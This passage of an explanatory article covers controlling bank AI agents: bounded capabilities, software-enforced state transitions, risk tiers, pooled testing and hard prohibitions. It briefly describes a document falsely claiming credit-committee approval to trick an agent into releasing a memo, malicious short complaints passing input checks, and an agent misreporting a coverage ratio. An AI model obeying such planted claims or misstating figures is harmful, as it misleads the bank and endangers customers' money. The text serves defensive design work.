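| Invented agent | Cases passed to staff each day | Cost of staff time | Error cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 50 | $250 | $50 |
| Payment agent | 5 | $50 | Up to $2,250 |

The figures assume, as before, that staff cost $60 an hour and take five minutes for a refund and ten for a payment. A narrow range is clearly worthwhile for the payment agent, while the refund agent could reasonably have a wider one.

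This reply deals well with unusual wording and new types of case, but less well with attacks, because a malicious message can also be a short complaint in English. Some boundaries are also hard to enforce. Software can count words, but checking whether a complaint is really about a card charge may require a language model, which can make mistakes. The bank therefore still needs to limit what the agent can do with an input that wrongly passes the checks.

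### Validating bounded capabilities

Szpruch and colleagues propose dividing agents into smaller parts, called capabilities, and validating those. A capability is an AI component that carries out a clearly specified, bounded set of actions. Each capability's definition includes the tools and data it may use, the rules that software must enforce, and the evidence needed to validate and monitor it. The bank keeps a catalogue of approved capabilities and builds each agent from them.

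Ordinary software controls the order of the steps. It keeps track of the current state, such as "draft finished, approval pending", and has a list of the actions allowed in each state. In symbols, if the current state is s and the agent takes action a, the next state is

δ(s, a).

If the list has no entry for an action in that state, the action cannot happen. Every decision about what to allow must follow fixed rules that don't depend on the language model.

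In their main example, an agent retrieves a company's accounts, calculates ratios, drafts a credit memo and releases it. An agent with limits only in its prompt could use accounts that are 26 months old when policy allows 18. It could also count some earnings twice and report a coverage ratio of 2.82 when the true figure is 1.82. Or it might read a document that falsely claims the credit committee has approved the loan, and release the memo.

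In the controlled version, software checks the date of the accounts and recalculates the ratios. It releases the memo only after an authenticated approval appears in the records, so merely writing that the memo was approved does not release it.

The bank also gives each use of an agent a tier, based on five factors: the agent's autonomy, the actions it may take, the possible harm, its exposure to outside inputs, and how easily the bank can recover from errors. Permitted actions and possible harm count most. Tier 4, the highest-risk tier, covers autonomous transactions, so it would include the payment agent. The drafting agent would be in Tier 1.

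The bank applies the existing test results for each capability to any new use of it. It re-evaluates the new use if any of the first four factors increases, if recovery becomes harder, or if the use needs a new capability or a substantially new sequence of steps. This could save a lot of work. If three agents use the same refund capability and each has completed 1,000 runs without a failure, the bank can pool the 3,000 runs and lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.1%. But pooling is valid only if all three agents send the capability similar inputs.

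The evidence for the method is worked examples, with no measured results. Model-risk managers from several banks, including HSBC and Truist, reviewed earlier drafts, which suggests the approach fits how banks operate but not that it prevents losses. Some of the fixed rules depend on scores, such as a score for how well the agent's current task matches verified knowledge. If a language model produced such a score, the wording of an input could still influence the decision.

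The hardest problem is that capabilities can fail in combination. Suppose one capability finds the customer's account, another calculates the refund and a third credits it. If the first picks the wrong account, the second may calculate the correct amount for that account and the third may credit it within the $200 limit. The second and third have done what the bank validated them to do, but the money has gone to the wrong person. If each capability worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work only about 97% of the time. Their errors may not be independent, since a bad result from one step can give the next an input unlike those the bank tested it on.

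Szpruch and colleagues acknowledge that testing capabilities separately can miss such interactions, and they require tests of the whole process before deployment. Those tests become less practical as the agent gets more freedom. The credit memo example allows only one successful order of steps. An agent that could choose any of four actions at each of six steps would have 4,096 possible sequences, before counting differences in wording. Restricting the order makes an agent easier to validate but removes some of the flexibility that made it more useful than ordinary software, though the restriction is probably worthwhile for the payment agent.

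### Scores and fixed prohibitions

Good scores elsewhere can't offset a prohibition or the gates described earlier, so a prohibition can protect the bank even when the agent doesn't behave as its score predicted. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

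Their separate safety score illustrates the problem. It is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where severity runs up to 1. An agent that commits a violation of severity 1 in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. So does one that commits minor violations of severity 0.25 in 4% of tasks. A bank might tolerate the second agent while it fixed the problem, but not the first if its violations were payments to criminals.

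A bank could forbid the payment agent from paying any supplier whose account number has changed in the past 24 hours, unless an employee has confirmed the change with the supplier. The payment system would enforce this even if the agent had a perfect test record and a low-risk score. Szpruch and colleagues go further and limit agents in their highest-risk tier to actions the bank has explicitly permitted.

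Prohibitions cover only the dangers someone has anticipated, and too many can make an agent useless. Software can also enforce only rules it can check. It can compare account numbers and dates, but it can't reliably enforce "do not mislead customers". Szpruch and colleagues advise treating rules like this as non-binding and accounting for the risk that remains. Scores and monitoring are more useful for managing that risk, and for deciding how much testing each agent needs.

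Prohibitions suit actions that are serious, hard to reverse and easy for software to recognise. If an agent is barred from paying new accounts and a supplier urgently needs payment to one, an employee can confirm the details and send the money herself, without relaxing the rule for the agent.
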